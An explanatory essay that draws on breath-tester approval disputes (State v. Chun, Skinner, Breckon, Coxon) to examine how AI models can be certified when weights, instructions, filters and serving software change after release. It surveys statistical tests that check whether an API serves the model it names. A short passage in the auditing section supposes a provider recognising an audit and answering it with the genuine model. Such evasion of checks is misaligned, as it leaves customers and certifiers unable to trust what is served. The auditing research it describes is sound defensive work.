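# Certifying AI systems that change after approval, as seen in breath-testing device disputes

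## How breath-testing instruments work and how they are approved

Certification is a formal decision, usually by a regulator or an independent assessor, that a product meets a stated standard. It fits AI models poorly because developers keep changing them after release, while the certificate describes the version the assessor examined. Police breath testing has had a similar problem for decades. After a government approves a type of instrument, the sensors age, technicians recalibrate the units and the manufacturer rewrites the software. Drivers charged with drunk driving in the United States, Britain and Ireland have argued in court that the device in the police station was no longer the one the government had approved. Judges had to work out what an approval covers, how much a device can change before its approval no longer applies, and who gets to check.

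### From breath to a reading

An evidential breath tester produces a measurement that a court can accept as proof of a driver's alcohol level. Screening devices are a separate class and give only a preliminary result.

Breath testing works because some of the alcohol in the blood crosses into the air in the alveoli, the small air sacs in the lungs where blood and breath exchange gases. The first air a person breathes out comes from the mouth and throat and has had little contact with the alveoli. As deeper air follows, the alcohol concentration climbs and then levels off, and the instrument needs a sample from this plateau. New Jersey's instruments therefore rejected any breath shorter than 4.5 seconds or smaller than 1.5 litres, and any breath in which the reading was still changing by more than one percent in a quarter of a second.

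New Jersey used the Alcotest 7110 MKIII-C, made by Draeger Safety Diagnostics and challenged in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the case that recurs most often in this history. The instrument measures the alcohol in every breath in two ways. It passes infrared through a chamber of breath and calculates the concentration from how much energy the alcohol absorbs. It also draws a small sample from the same chamber into a fuel cell, where a catalyst oxidises the alcohol, and the amount of electricity this produces shows how much alcohol was present. Because the two methods rely on different physics, each is a useful check on the other, although a correction for ageing fuel cells made the two readings less independent than Draeger had claimed.

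Both methods measure alcohol in breath, but New Jersey's law sets its limit for alcohol in blood. The instrument converts its breath reading to a blood level on the assumption that blood holds 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. The court found that this ratio understates the blood level of the vast majority of people and overstates it for a very small number. Britain avoids the conversion by setting its limits for alcohol in breath. The higher of the two limits in the Home Office's *A Guide to Type Approval Procedures for Evidential Breath Alcohol Analysis Instruments* (2013) is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath.

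Under a fixed limit, an error of a few thousandths of a percent can decide a drunk-driving case. In 1951 New Jersey treated a blood alcohol level of 0.15 percent as grounds for presuming that a driver was drunk. Since 1983 a reading at the limit has been an offence in itself (a per se offence), with no further evidence of impairment needed. In 2003 the legislature lowered the limit from 0.10 to 0.08 percent and set new penalties. A first offender just over 0.08 lost their driving licence for three months, while one at 0.10 lost it for seven to twelve months.

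Errors of that size are normal. The International Organisation of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body, writes model regulations for measuring instruments. Its *Evidential breath analysers* (2021) allows an instrument seeking approval to err by 0.020 milligrams per litre of breath or 5 percent, whichever is greater, and an instrument already in service by 0.030 milligrams per litre or 7.5 percent. At the 2,100 ratio, New Jersey's 0.08 percent limit corresponds to about 0.38 milligrams per litre, and the in-service allowance to roughly 0.006 percent. A driver with a true level of 0.075 percent could therefore produce a reading of 0.081 on an instrument that met the international standard. New Jersey reduces this risk by taking the lowest of four readings (two breaths, two methods) and dropping the third decimal, so that 0.079 becomes 0.07. Britain prosecutes on the lower of two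 breaths and also rounds down.

### Approval, calibration and control test

The instrument flushes out each breath sample before it takes the next, so nobody can retest the same breath. Confidence in a reading therefore has to come from three checks on the instrument, some closer to the driver's own test than others.

Type approval is an official decision that police may use a given design. In Britain, at least two police forces normally try a new instrument first. Laboratories then vary its power supply, temperature and humidity, shake it, and test it with 18 substances other than drinking alcohol that might be on a person's breath, including acetone and toluene. A laboratory nominated by the Home Office runs 20 samples of each of nine test gases through it and examines the software. These tests are good evidence that the design can measure alcohol accurately under varied conditions, but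 much weaker evidence about any particular unit. Part 2 of OIML's *Evidential breath analysers* (2021) allows a laboratory to evaluate a type on a single instrument, and the Home Office asks for three. The tests don't establish whether the unit in a given police station matches those samples after years of use and repair.

Calibration addresses that question for one unit at a time. A technician compares the unit with a known reference and adjusts it. In New Jersey, a State Police coordinator connects the Alcotest to a simulator, a device that heats an alcohol solution to produce vapour resembling breath, and checks the readings at 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 percent. British instruments need a service and a calibration check every six months and must stop working if the check is more than 28 days late. A successful calibration shows that the unit read correctly at those concentrations on that day.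 If the unit develops a fault a month later, the next calibration may detect it but not show when it began.

The control test closes most of that gap, because it is part of every breath test. In New Jersey, an officer first watches the driver for twenty minutes to make sure that no fresh alcohol enters the mouth. The instrument samples the room air, then runs the first control test by measuring vapour from a solution at 0.10 percent. The test continues only if the result is between 0.095 and 0.105. The driver then gives two breaths at least two minutes apart, and a third if the first two readings differ by more than the allowed tolerance. A second control test ends the sequence. Passing both control tests is strong evidence that the sensors were working when the driver gave the breaths.

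A check against a reference sample tests the instrument at only one concentration, and it is only as reliable as the sample. Each of Minnesota's roughly 220 instruments holds a cylinder of gas with a known alcohol content. When officers fitted a new cylinder, they typed in its details, which the instrument used until the next change. According to the Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension's *DataMaster updates* (2025), the bureau learned in September 2025 that officers had installed some cylinders incorrectly. By 6 November it had confirmed errors at nine locations, potentially affecting 455 cases, and had reserved cylinder changes for its own staff.

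Control tests also miss any fault that arises only with a human subject. The Alcotest's firmware, the software built into the instrument, contained a programming error that could misreport the result when a driver gave a third breath. No control test could have exposed the error, because the sensors were working properly and the mistake was in the later arithmetic. None of the three checks tests the 2,100 ratio either, because each uses a reference gas or vapour that has no corresponding blood alcohol level. Support for the ratio comes from separate studies that compared drinkers' blood and breath.

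Officials can certify a type of instrument, a single unit, or the process a company uses to make and maintain its units. According to Australia's National Measurement Institute (NMI, 2025), regulators there approve an instrument's "pattern", or type, and certify individual instruments under a separate provision. Britain also regulates the process by requiring the factory to hold accreditation to ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, and calibration facilities to meet a similar standard for laboratories. A process certificate is evidence that a company follows orderly procedures, but a well-run factory can still ship a faulty instrument, so the British scheme also requires product tests.

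### State v. Chun

New Jersey adopted the Alcotest because its old breathalyzers were failing and replacement parts were no longer available. After a pilot in Pennsauken, a trial judge in *State v. Foley* (2003) found the device reliable. The state then began using it in other towns, and its manufacturer, Draeger, revised the firmware with the State Police. One revision doubled the allowed difference between readings. Twenty people facing drunk-driving charges in Middlesex County challenged their results. The state asked the trial court to treat *Foley* as settling the matter in all their cases, but the court refused.

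The state's Supreme Court took over the case in December 2005 and appointed a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, as special master to hear evidence and report findings to the court. Over four months, King heard eleven witnesses for the state and two experts for the defendants. Draeger declined his invitation to join the proceedings and would not disclose the source code, the human-readable instructions from which the firmware is built. King therefore had to rely on black-box tests, which check a device's outputs on known samples without examining its internal workings. In February 2007 he reported that the Alcotest was reliable, provided that the state made certain changes.

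Draeger then changed its mind and asked to intervene as a party. Its intervention made it possible to inspect the source code, and the court sent the case back to King for a second hearing. Each side hired a software firm, and the firms disagreed. After ten more days of testimony, King reached the same conclusion with a longer list of changes.

On 17 March 2008 the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the Alcotest, running firmware version 3.11, was generally reliable and that prosecutors could use its results, subject to conditions. The state had to halve the tolerance, recalibrate every six months instead of every year, correct the third-breath error and re-enable a feature that shuts the device down after a catastrophic software fault. Women over sixty, some of whom cannot blow 1.5 litres, would have to blow only 1.2 litres. Only the manufacturer could alter the firmware in future, every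 printed result had to show the version number, and the state had to give the public detailed notice of revisions. For pending cases, the court prescribed calculations that judges could use to identify printed results outside the proper tolerance.

The ruling approved one version and ordered that it be replaced with another that did not yet exist. The parties asked for an independent software firm to review future revisions, but the court declined to appoint one and left the question for any later challenge.

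By the time of an order from the New Jersey Supreme Court (2023), Draeger had discontinued the 7110 and the state was using a successor, the Alcotest 9510. The court chose one defendant's case to test the new model and paused many prosecutions that relied on it. After more than two years of argument, mostly over who would pay for experts, the defendant withdrew her challenge. The justices dismissed the case on 19 December 2025 without deciding whether the 9510 is reliable (New Jersey Courts, *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters*, 2025). Some of the lessons of 2008 had also not been applied to the 9510. In July 2025, Hilton's *Interim Guidance on Refusal Prosecutions with Alcotest 9510 Instruments* told police chiefs that technicians were still updating its firmware to apply the 1.2-litre minimum to women of 60 and over.

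### How an AI model changes after release

A large language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, consists of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training (often many billions of them), and software that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers change the weights in two main ways. In fine-tuning, they continue training a finished model on new examples, perhaps to improve its medical answers or to stop it from giving dangerous ones. Because the same weights serve many purposes, fine-tuning for one task can unintentionally change behaviour on others. In retraining, developers produce a new set of weights, often with more data and a different training method, and may still sell the result under the old product name.

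Much of an AI system can change while the model's weights stay the same. Most commercial models receive standing instructions from the developer, which users usually do not see, that set the model's tone, its tools and the requests it should refuse. Separate filters screen inputs and outputs. A developer can rewrite the instructions or the filters within hours, and a patch, or small change to correct a fault, often takes this form. Engineers also alter the software that runs the model. For example, they may store each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes some of its answers.

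The categories of type, unit and process therefore apply differently to AI. Copies of a weights file are identical and do not wear out, so the ageing of individual units, which takes up much of the breath-test record, is largely not a problem. But two companies can run the same weights under different instructions and filters, and their systems will then behave differently. A certificate for the weights resembles type approval, while a certificate for one company's complete set-up is closer to the verification of a unit. Certifying the developer's process avoids choosing between the two but shows little about any particular version. Four kinds of change recur in the breath-test disputes, and each has a rough counterpart in AI.

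| Change | In a breath tester | In an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Drift: results shift without anyone intending it | A fuel cell reacts more slowly as it ages | The weights stay fixed, but users ask new kinds of question and the training data go out of date |
| Recalibration: adjustment against a reference | A technician adjusts a unit to match a sample of known alcohol content | A developer resets a filter's threshold using fresh examples that people have labelled |
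| Update: deliberate alteration | Draeger revises the Alcotest's firmware after *Foley* | A developer fine-tunes the weights, or edits the instructions, filters or running software |
| Replacement: a new system takes over the old one's job | The Alcotest 9510 succeeds the 7110 | A newly trained model succeeds the old one, sometimes under the same name |

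## What exactly an approval covers

British law lets a prosecutor rely on a breath reading, however accurate, only if it comes from a type of device that the Secretary of State has approved. In *Kemsley v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2004), a defence expert described modifications to an Intoximeter, the make of instrument in most of these cases, made in response to complaints that it failed to recognise alcohol left in the mouth. The High Court noted that the driver's reading would have been inadmissible if the trial judge had accepted that the device was no longer the approved one. Drivers therefore had a reason to argue about valves and version numbers even when nothing suggested that the instrument had misread their breath.

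The English courts had to settle what to compare a device with, and which side has to show that it has changed.

### Approval by name

When evidential breath testing began in 1983, the government's order approved the Lion Intoximeter 3000 by name, according to Callow's *Challenging the Breath Testing and Breath Analysis Devices*. The manufacturer went on altering the instrument. In July 1987 the Home Secretary, Douglas Hurd, described further changes in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 23 July 1987 vol 120 c347W*). During servicing, the manufacturer would correct faults in the clock, including its handling of leap years, add a self-check for the acetone detector and improve the memory. Hurd called the changes minor because none of them affected the analytical functions, and he mentioned no new approval.

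The distinction between analytical and other functions is sensible, but the acetone detector is a borderline case. It is meant to keep acetone on the breath from being measured as alcohol, so a fault in it could affect a result.

In *Young v Flint*, reported the same year in the Road Traffic Reports, the court accepted that an alteration can be so fundamental that an approved device loses its approval, or at least stops being an example of the device the minister approved. This gave drivers an argument, but "fundamental" is vague, and an order that identifies a device by its trade name gives a court little to compare an alteration with.

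### The 1998 description

Most of the litigation arose from a 1998 order covering the Intoximeter EC/IR. The order names the manufacturer, Intoximeters Inc of St Louis, and lists three components that courts could then compare a device against: the instrument, its gas delivery system (the cylinder, valves and pipes that supply gas for the control test) and "software version EC/IR-UK 5.23".

In *Richardson v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2003), Mr Justice Stanley Burnton said that a device could fall outside the approval because it had never matched the description in the order, or because later alterations meant that it no longer did. An Intoximeter without the gas delivery system would fall outside it, as would one running a significantly different version of the firmware. But a driver had no defence if he showed only that the device had changed since the minister approved it. The changes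 had to be such that the words of the order no longer applied.

Under this reading, the approval attaches to a written description, so a device is compared with that description and not with the instruments the laboratory tested. The outcome depends on how much detail the drafter included. The approval stops covering a device if a part mentioned in the order changes, at least if the change is significant, but parts the order omits can change freely as long as the whole device still fits the description.

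### Who has to prove the version

The firmware version number is the easiest item on the 1998 list to check against the order, but drivers have more trouble seeing it than any other item. Mary Skinner gave two breath samples at Staines police station in October 2002, and both read 72 against a limit of 35. Her lawyer demanded strict proof that the instrument was running version 5.23. The prosecution's expert had tested the instrument, but under cross-examination he could not say what firmware was in it. The district judge acknowledged that she had no direct evidence of the installed version but convicted Skinner anyway. She reasoned that if a bare assertion by the defence were enough, prosecutors would have to prove the version formally in every case.

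The High Court agreed in *Skinner v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2004), where Lord Justice Rose held that a court may assume a device has the correct firmware when there is no evidence to the contrary. Mr Justice Pitchford considered the inference strong on these facts because the instrument matched the approval in every observable respect and the supplier should have delivered it with version 5.23, as the approval required. Engineers had also inspected and calibrated it several times and found it fully operational, and nobody had sent it back to the laboratory for modification.

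Some of these facts are stronger evidence than others. The maintenance history is evidence about this unit, although calibrating an instrument reveals little about which version it is running. The point about supply assumes that the supplier did what it should have done, which was the matter in dispute. The prosecution's expert had also mentioned a different instrument that might have been running unapproved firmware, but Pitchford gave this no weight because it came without any detail.

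*Skinner* also left the instrument's settings outside the approval. The district judge had found that someone might have altered them. Pitchford answered that such changes would not have involved the software programme and had nothing to do with the gas delivery system. But in a case heard alongside Skinner's, a defence expert had suggested that the settings might make breath readings unfavourable compared with blood readings. If he was right, a device could fully match its description and still give drivers different readings from the one the laboratory tested.

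In *Fearnley v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2005), the driver's defence statement demanded that the prosecution prove the machine ran software version UK 5.23. Mr Justice Field held that the prosecution did not have to. Because the machine was of an approved type, the court could presume that it had the specified software until the driver produced some evidence that it did not. This evidential burden requires the driver only to produce enough evidence to raise a real question about the firmware, after which the prosecution must prove that it is right. Field found the presumption plainly consistent with the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The prosecution in *Fearnley* nevertheless proved the version with an engineer's report, so formal proof was at least possible.

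The courts lost patience in the High Court case *Murphy v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2006). Gerard Murphy's lower reading was 90. His case took 44 hearings, and more than four years passed between his arrest and his trial. His lawyers had at one stage disputed the accuracy of the analysis, the identity of the manufacturer and the minister's decision to approve the device. By the trial, their only remaining claim was that software changes had taken the instrument out of its approval, and neither side called evidence on it. The court held that the trial judge was entitled to assume that the instrument contained the software and gas delivery system it had when the minister approved it, and that he did not have to consider the issue unless somebody produced evidence. The judges called the history of the case scandalous. They were dealing with tactics as well as law, but the rule they applied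 also covers a driver with a genuine doubt.

Two earlier rulings had already limited the other ways to challenge a device in court. According to summaries published by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, the High Court held in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Andrew Earle Anthony Brown* (2001) that anyone who thought a type of device generally unreliable should complain to the Home Secretary. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Memery* (2002), it held that the Crown Court could not hear a challenge to the approval itself. A driver could still bring evidence that a particular reading was wrong, but it was left to the Home Office to decide whether the type deserved its approval and, in practice, whether the units in use still matched the approved type.

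### The test in *Breckon*

Clive Breckon argued that the instrument that tested him was not the approved device because it had a manual valve for switching between two gas cylinders. The Home Office's published guide to type approval called for an automatic valve, and the manufacturer had signed an agreement with the Home Office that referred to the guide.

In *Breckon v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2007), Mr Justice Nelson rejected the argument. According to the extract in *Drink Drive Case Notes*, he found no reference to the guide or the agreement in the schedule to the 1998 order, and no reason to read either document into it. He held that a modified device remains approved if the description in the schedule still properly applies to it, a test that later courts have used. Police had removed one of two cylinders from some instruments, but this did not affect approval because it did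 not change how the device worked. A manual valve did not affect approval either, since the machine was still an Intoximeter EC/IR with a gas delivery system.

Mr Justice Cranston restated the test in *Coxon v Manchester City Magistrates Court* (2010). He said that a description means the "essence or identity" of a device, which a court judges by common sense from its build and function, and which is separate from its reliability and quality. He also thought that an approval could include details that are not part of the description in this sense, such as the manufacturer's name. The driver's expert had been unable to say that the version in use differed sufficiently from the approved one, and the district judge dismissed his conclusion as speculation.

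*Coxon* loosens the rule more than it may seem to. Under *Richardson*, a court could compare a device's version number with the order. After *Coxon*, a driver who finds a different number may still have to show that the difference affects the device's essence, which seems difficult without knowing what the manufacturer changed.

### What a short description leaves out

The serious objection to these cases is that a short description lets a manufacturer change a great deal without anyone outside noticing. In *Robertson v DPP*, another of the cases Callow collects, software changes did not take a device outside its approval order. The presumption makes this worse because a driver must bring evidence about what is inside a sealed instrument that belongs to the police and runs code the manufacturer controls. Each rule is tolerable alone, but together they mean that a change can go unexamined,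 because the broad description still covers the device and nobody can prove in court that the change happened.

Nelson's reply was that "there must be room to make sensible modifications" without a new approval each time. The LCCSA's summary of *Breckon* adds that writing every detail of a device's functioning into its approval would serve no purpose. This is persuasive for valves and cylinders. If an approval listed every part, fitting a slightly different replacement would make a working instrument unapproved, and every driver tested on it since would have grounds to appeal. The courts also answered that a driver who doubts a reading can challenge it directly, without relying on the approval.

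Both replies are weaker for firmware. An engineer can look at a manual valve and see what it does and what it cannot affect. A few altered lines of code can change how a result is calculated while every control test still passes, as the Alcotest's third-breath error shows. Drivers would also struggle to challenge the reading, because the fault leaves no trace in the evidence they normally receive. Unlike a valve, however, firmware can be identified without dismantling the instrument, which can print its firmware version on every result. The prosecution in *Skinner* rightly argued that dismantling the machine without cause would be absurd, but that argument is strong only if there is no easier way to check whether the machine has changed.

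### How the Home Office came to name versions

By 2013 the Home Office had moved towards the stricter view. Its guide for manufacturers, published that June, made the firmware version part of the approval order and required a new version number and a new order for any revision. The Home Office also told manufacturers to have the instrument put its version number on every report. It required the firmware in police instruments to be identical to the firmware the laboratory had tested, with a digital signature to guarantee this. Such a signature is a code computed from a file's contents with a secret key, and it stops matching if anyone alters the file. It ties the version number to specific firmware, which a manufacturer could otherwise change without changing the number.

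Hardware came under a similar rule. A manufacturer had to sign an agreement not to change the approved instrument without consent. The agreement exempted electronic components of equivalent specification and data parameters on an agreed list. For that list, the manufacturer had to sort the instrument's variables into constants for the jurisdiction, constants for the unit, occasional adjustments and calibration factors, and state when each could change. This deals with the gap that *Skinner* left around settings, but only between the manufacturer and the Home Office.

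Manufacturers also had to deposit the source code and supply an exemplar, an instrument identical to the approved one. The laboratory could use the exemplar to test a proposed modification before recommending it for approval. The Home Office could waive the police trials for a modified version of an approved instrument. The laboratory could also test the software, for example by repeating part of the developer's validation, running breath tests across midnight and across the change between summer and winter time, and checking that the instrument did nothing it should not do. The guide also settled Breckon's complaint about the cylinder by allowing units with a single cylinder to omit the changeover valve.

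The approvals only partly show how the devices changed. The Home Office's list, *Approved breath alcohol analysis testing devices*, gives a version for the Intoximeter approved in 2005 (5.23) but none for the two other instruments approved on the same day. Scotland's approval of August 2014 covers Intoximeter version 5.40. In April 2020 the Home Office issued a new approval for the Lion Intoxilyser 6000UK, covering software version 2.34, a particular cabinet and a modified gas delivery system, the component at issue in *Breckon*.

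Under *Breckon*, the guide and the agreement are not part of the approval. A manufacturer that changes a component without consent therefore breaks its promise to the Home Office, but the driver's reading stands if the device still fits the approved description. Only what the order itself names can help the driver. The printed version number is useful because it gives the driver evidence about the firmware.

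### What an AI certificate would have to name

A certificate that gave only a model's trade name would have the same weakness as the 1983 order, and for AI the name is an even poorer guide to what was approved. Developers often sell access through a short name that points to whichever version they currently recommend. In October 2024, for example, OpenAI moved the name "gpt-4o" from its May version to its August version, so customers whose programs used the short name began to receive answers from a different version without changing anything themselves. Customers could avoid the switch by requesting a dated version. A date identifies the model better than a trade name does, but it is still a label that the developer assigns, like a firmware number.

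A certifier could identify the weights more precisely by recording a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one number in the file changes. The behaviour users see also depends on several other components, and the certifier would have to decide which of them to include in the description.

| Part of the system | What a certificate could record | What can change if it is left out |
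|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of the file | Almost anything the model does |
| Instructions | The full text, or a hash of it | Tone, refusals, willingness to act without asking |
| Filters | The filter models and the thresholds at which they block | Which dangerous requests get through |
| Tools | A list, with the permissions attached to each | Whether the system can only answer, or can also send, buy and delete |
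| Settings | Values such as the degree of randomness and the limit on reasoning | Accuracy, and consistency between repeated answers |
| Serving software | Version, and the number of digits kept for each weight | Small shifts in many answers |

A certificate that specified all six components would be obsolete within days, because developers adjust instructions and filters all the time, but one that specified only the weights would leave out most of what separates a safe deployment from an unsafe one. The Home Office's approach suggests a middle course, in which the certificate fixes some components exactly and lists others as parameters that may change within stated bounds. Setting bounds seems feasible for a filter threshold, but there is no obvious way to do it for a page of instructions, where changing one sentence can alter behaviour across many topics.

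On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A certificate that described only the weights would cover both products, although Fable is meant to refuse requests that Mythos will answer. A certificate that identified the product by name would distinguish them, but it would also have to specify what happens when Anthropic revises the safeguards and keeps the name.

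How Cranston's "essence or identity" applies here depends on what the certificate is for. A breath tester has one job, and a judge can ask whether the altered machine still does it in the same way. If an assessor certifies how well a model solves engineering problems, Fable and Mythos are probably the same thing for most purposes, and results for one are good evidence about the other, except where a safeguard intervenes. If the assessor certifies that members of the public cannot get help with a cyberattack, the safeguards are the essence, and a test of Mythos provides very little evidence about Fable. A certificate would therefore have to state the claim it supports as well as the components it covers. Otherwise a developer could rely on it for a purpose the assessor never tested, because the description of the components would still fit.

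### Checking that a provider serves the model it names

Even an exact description is not much help if nobody can tell whether the deployed system matches it. A customer who uses a model over the internet sees only its answers, much as a driver sees only the printed result of a breath test. The provider may have stored the weights with fewer digits, fine-tuned them, or substituted a cheaper model.

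*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) describes a statistical test for whether a provider is serving the same model as a reference copy. The tester sends the same prompts to both, collects several answers from each, and measures the distance between the two sets of texts. If both sets come from the same model, shuffling the answers between them should make little difference to the distance. A real distance much larger than the shuffled ones indicates that the models differ. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent over a range of alterations, so it would catch a typical alteration about three times in four. Two independent runs on fresh samples would both miss such a change only about 5 percent of the time, but running the test twice produces more false alarms. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial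 services for four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released.

That result is evidence of differences, not of deceit or harm. A provider's ordinary engineering choices could produce them, and some may not matter to any customer. But the result still shows that a model's name didn't reliably describe what customers received, even though anyone could download the genuine weights and compare.

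A provider that wanted to cheat could try to recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to be hard to recognise, because its prompts can look like ordinary use. It compares each of the provider's answers with many answers to the same prompt from an authentic copy, and ranks it among them. If the models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly. In the paper's experiments, the test detected reduced precision, harmful fine-tuning and substitution of a different model more reliably than earlier tests with the same number of queries.

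A cheaper check uses the probabilities that some services report for each token, or word fragment, that a model produces. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin and colleagues requested a single token at a time and checked whether its average reported probability shifted. They could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. Because the check compares a service with its own past, it can detect changes since certification even if the customer has no reference copy of the model. It can't detect that the provider was serving the wrong model from the start.

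The main practical limit on the other two methods is access to a reference. Customers can download an open model, but only the developer has the weights for a model like Fable. The Home Office's exemplar suggests that the certifier could keep a copy, or controlled access to one, and test the public service against it. This would also make the evidential burden fairer, because a customer with a failed identity test would have the kind of specific evidence about a particular system that Mary Skinner's lawyer could not produce.

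Testing outputs alone will not catch every change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that tests relying only on text were weak against subtle changes and against providers that substitute a cheaper model for just a fraction of requests. Tests using the probabilities a model reports gave stronger guarantees, but many services do not provide them. The paper also discusses hardware that can attest to the software it is running, which would do for a model roughly what a digital signature does for a breath tester's firmware. Such an attestation covers only the files chosen for it, so the certifier would still have to decide whether to include the model's instructions and filters.

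## Drift and how it is detected

A breath tester or an AI service can still have every component listed on its certificate but no longer give the results it gave in laboratory testing. Drift is an unintended change in results over time. An update also changes results, but someone makes it deliberately and can usually say when. Random error is the scatter between repeated measurements by a system that has not changed. An instrument that reads one gas sample as 0.099, 0.101 and 0.100 shows random error, and the scatter largely cancels if a technician averages enough readings. Averaging does not remove drift, because drift shifts the average.

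The remedy for a surprising result depends on its cause. More readings reduce random error, recalibration or a new part corrects drift, and an update may call for a fresh assessment. Any of these causes could produce a single surprising result, so detecting drift takes repeated measurements against a reference that has stayed the same.

### The ageing fuel cell

The fuel cell in New Jersey's Alcotest is the best-documented case of drift in the breath-test disputes. The cell's electrical output rises as the alcohol reacts, peaks and then falls, and the area under the curve of output against time gives the amount of alcohol. As the cell ages, it reacts more slowly and less intensely to the same amount of alcohol, so the curve becomes lower and longer.

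As the New Jersey Supreme Court explained in *Chun*, the area under the fuel cell's output curve stays the same as the cell ages. An instrument that waited long enough would still get the right answer. But the Alcotest collects data for a limited time, so with an old cell it stops before the output has died away and reports too little alcohol. The error favours the driver and creates a gap between the fuel cell reading and the infrared one.

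Draeger wrote a partial correction for fuel cell aging into the firmware. If the fuel cell reads low in the control test, which indicates that it has aged, the firmware raises the fuel cell readings of the driver's breaths by up to 25 percent of the gap between them and the infrared readings. For example, if the infrared reading is 0.100 and the fuel cell reading is 0.092, the gap is 0.008, so the firmware can add at most 0.002, for a corrected reading of 0.094.

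In that example the correction makes no difference to the driver, because 0.092 and 0.094 both become 0.09 when the third decimal is dropped. It can matter closer to the legal limit of 0.08. If the infrared reading is 0.084 and the fuel cell reading is 0.079, the correction can add 0.00125 to the lower figure, bringing it to 0.08025. If the driver's other breath read higher, the reported result then rises from 0.07 to 0.08.

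The defendants objected that the two methods were then no longer independent. Draeger had promoted the instrument for its two independent measurements, and several witnesses had cited them as a reason to trust it. The objection has some force, because an uncorrected fuel cell reading might reveal that another substance on the breath had inflated the infrared reading. On a unit with an old cell, the firmware would move the fuel cell reading up to a quarter of the way towards the wrong figure. If the instrument compares the two readings after this correction, a gap of 0.013 could shrink to just under 0.010, which is within the tolerance the court set.

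The defendants also argued that since one undisclosed correction had come to light only in the second hearing, there might be others. The court responded that the Alcotest had measured known solutions accurately in black-box tests, which it would probably have failed if the code had a fundamental defect. The court also noted that the fuel cell reading was sometimes higher than the infrared one, in both control tests and drivers' tests, which would not happen if the firmware always raised the lower reading to match.

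Both are good answers to the fear that hidden code inflated every result. They are weaker evidence that the instrument's two readings are independent, because the known correction operates only when the control test indicates drift, and an instrument can pass a test on a known solution even if its two readings influence each other. The court's better argument was that a more accurate correction would have given drivers higher readings. Draeger could have programmed the Alcotest to estimate the whole missing tail and add it back, but the actual correction left at least three quarters of the gap in the driver's favour. The court accepted that the correction undercut Draeger's marketing claims but still found the instrument reliable.

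The court ordered the state to calibrate the units twice a year instead of once, noting that Draeger itself recommended that interval. The special master had reasoned that if technicians checked the units more often and replaced depleted cells, the firmware would have to correct fewer readings. The state had called this unnecessary and burdensome. Technicians cannot stop a cell from ageing, but the new schedule gives them a chance to replace an old one about every six months.

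### A claim of drift without data

A similar argument failed in Minnesota, where drivers challenged the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, which measures alcohol by infrared alone. According to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *In Re* (2012), their expert Timothy Black, a consultant on embedded computer systems, testified that changes in voltage, which he called power drift, could make readings unstable and that the source code could not detect or report them. In his view, subtle changes accumulated as a machine aged and inflated all its results, which still looked valid.

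The trial judge found no data showing that voltage had affected any reading. Black had documented his experiments poorly and had left much of the supporting material at home. The firm the drivers hired to analyse the code had also concluded that the instruments gave valid measurements. The state's Supreme Court upheld the ruling.

New Jersey's defendants could point to a mechanism that the manufacturer had confirmed, with a known direction and a visible sign in the control test. Black offered only a possible mechanism, but his claim was probably testable. If a change in voltage inflated every result, it should also have inflated the readings from reference samples, and years of those readings from an ageing machine would show an upward trend. A driver with one printed result cannot carry out that analysis, but an expert with the maintenance records could. The ruling establishes only that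 nobody had shown that voltage drifts.

### What changes around fixed weights

An AI model's weights do not age, so drift in a deployed system has to come from what surrounds them.

The inputs change first. People ask about new events, and those trying to get around a safety filter learn from one another which phrasings work. A filter that blocked 95 percent of dangerous requests in spring may block a smaller share by autumn, even if no one has changed it. The users change too. A system that a company tested with programmers may later attract schoolchildren, whose questions the tests didn't cover.

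Connected tools add another source of change, because a model that can search the web gives answers that depend on what the web contains that day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots scored the same items twice a day over several weeks. For every model, scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points for the presidential actions. The gap grew by another 0.06 to 0.14 points over the next 24 days. The experiment put the items in a new random order each day, which may explain part of the initial jump. The later growth is better evidence of drift, but it could reflect fresh search results, updates to the models or changes in how the companies routed requests.

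The last source is the software and hardware that run the model. Even a system that is working correctly gives slightly different internal numbers for identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues explain that servers process requests in batches, that the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic, and that successive requests may go to different chips. The resulting random error can hide a real fault.

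Anthropic's experience in the late summer of 2025 is a good example. The company runs its Claude models on three kinds of hardware, and users had complained for weeks that the answers were getting worse. In September it published an account of three separate faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises:

| Fault | Models and dates |
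|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Claude Sonnet 4; 16 percent of its requests in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| A wrong setting on servers using Google's chips corrupted the output | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| A bug in a compiler (software that translates code for a chip) interfered with the choice of the next word fragment | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

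Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. All three faults were in the infrastructure, so checking a hash of the weights would not have detected them.

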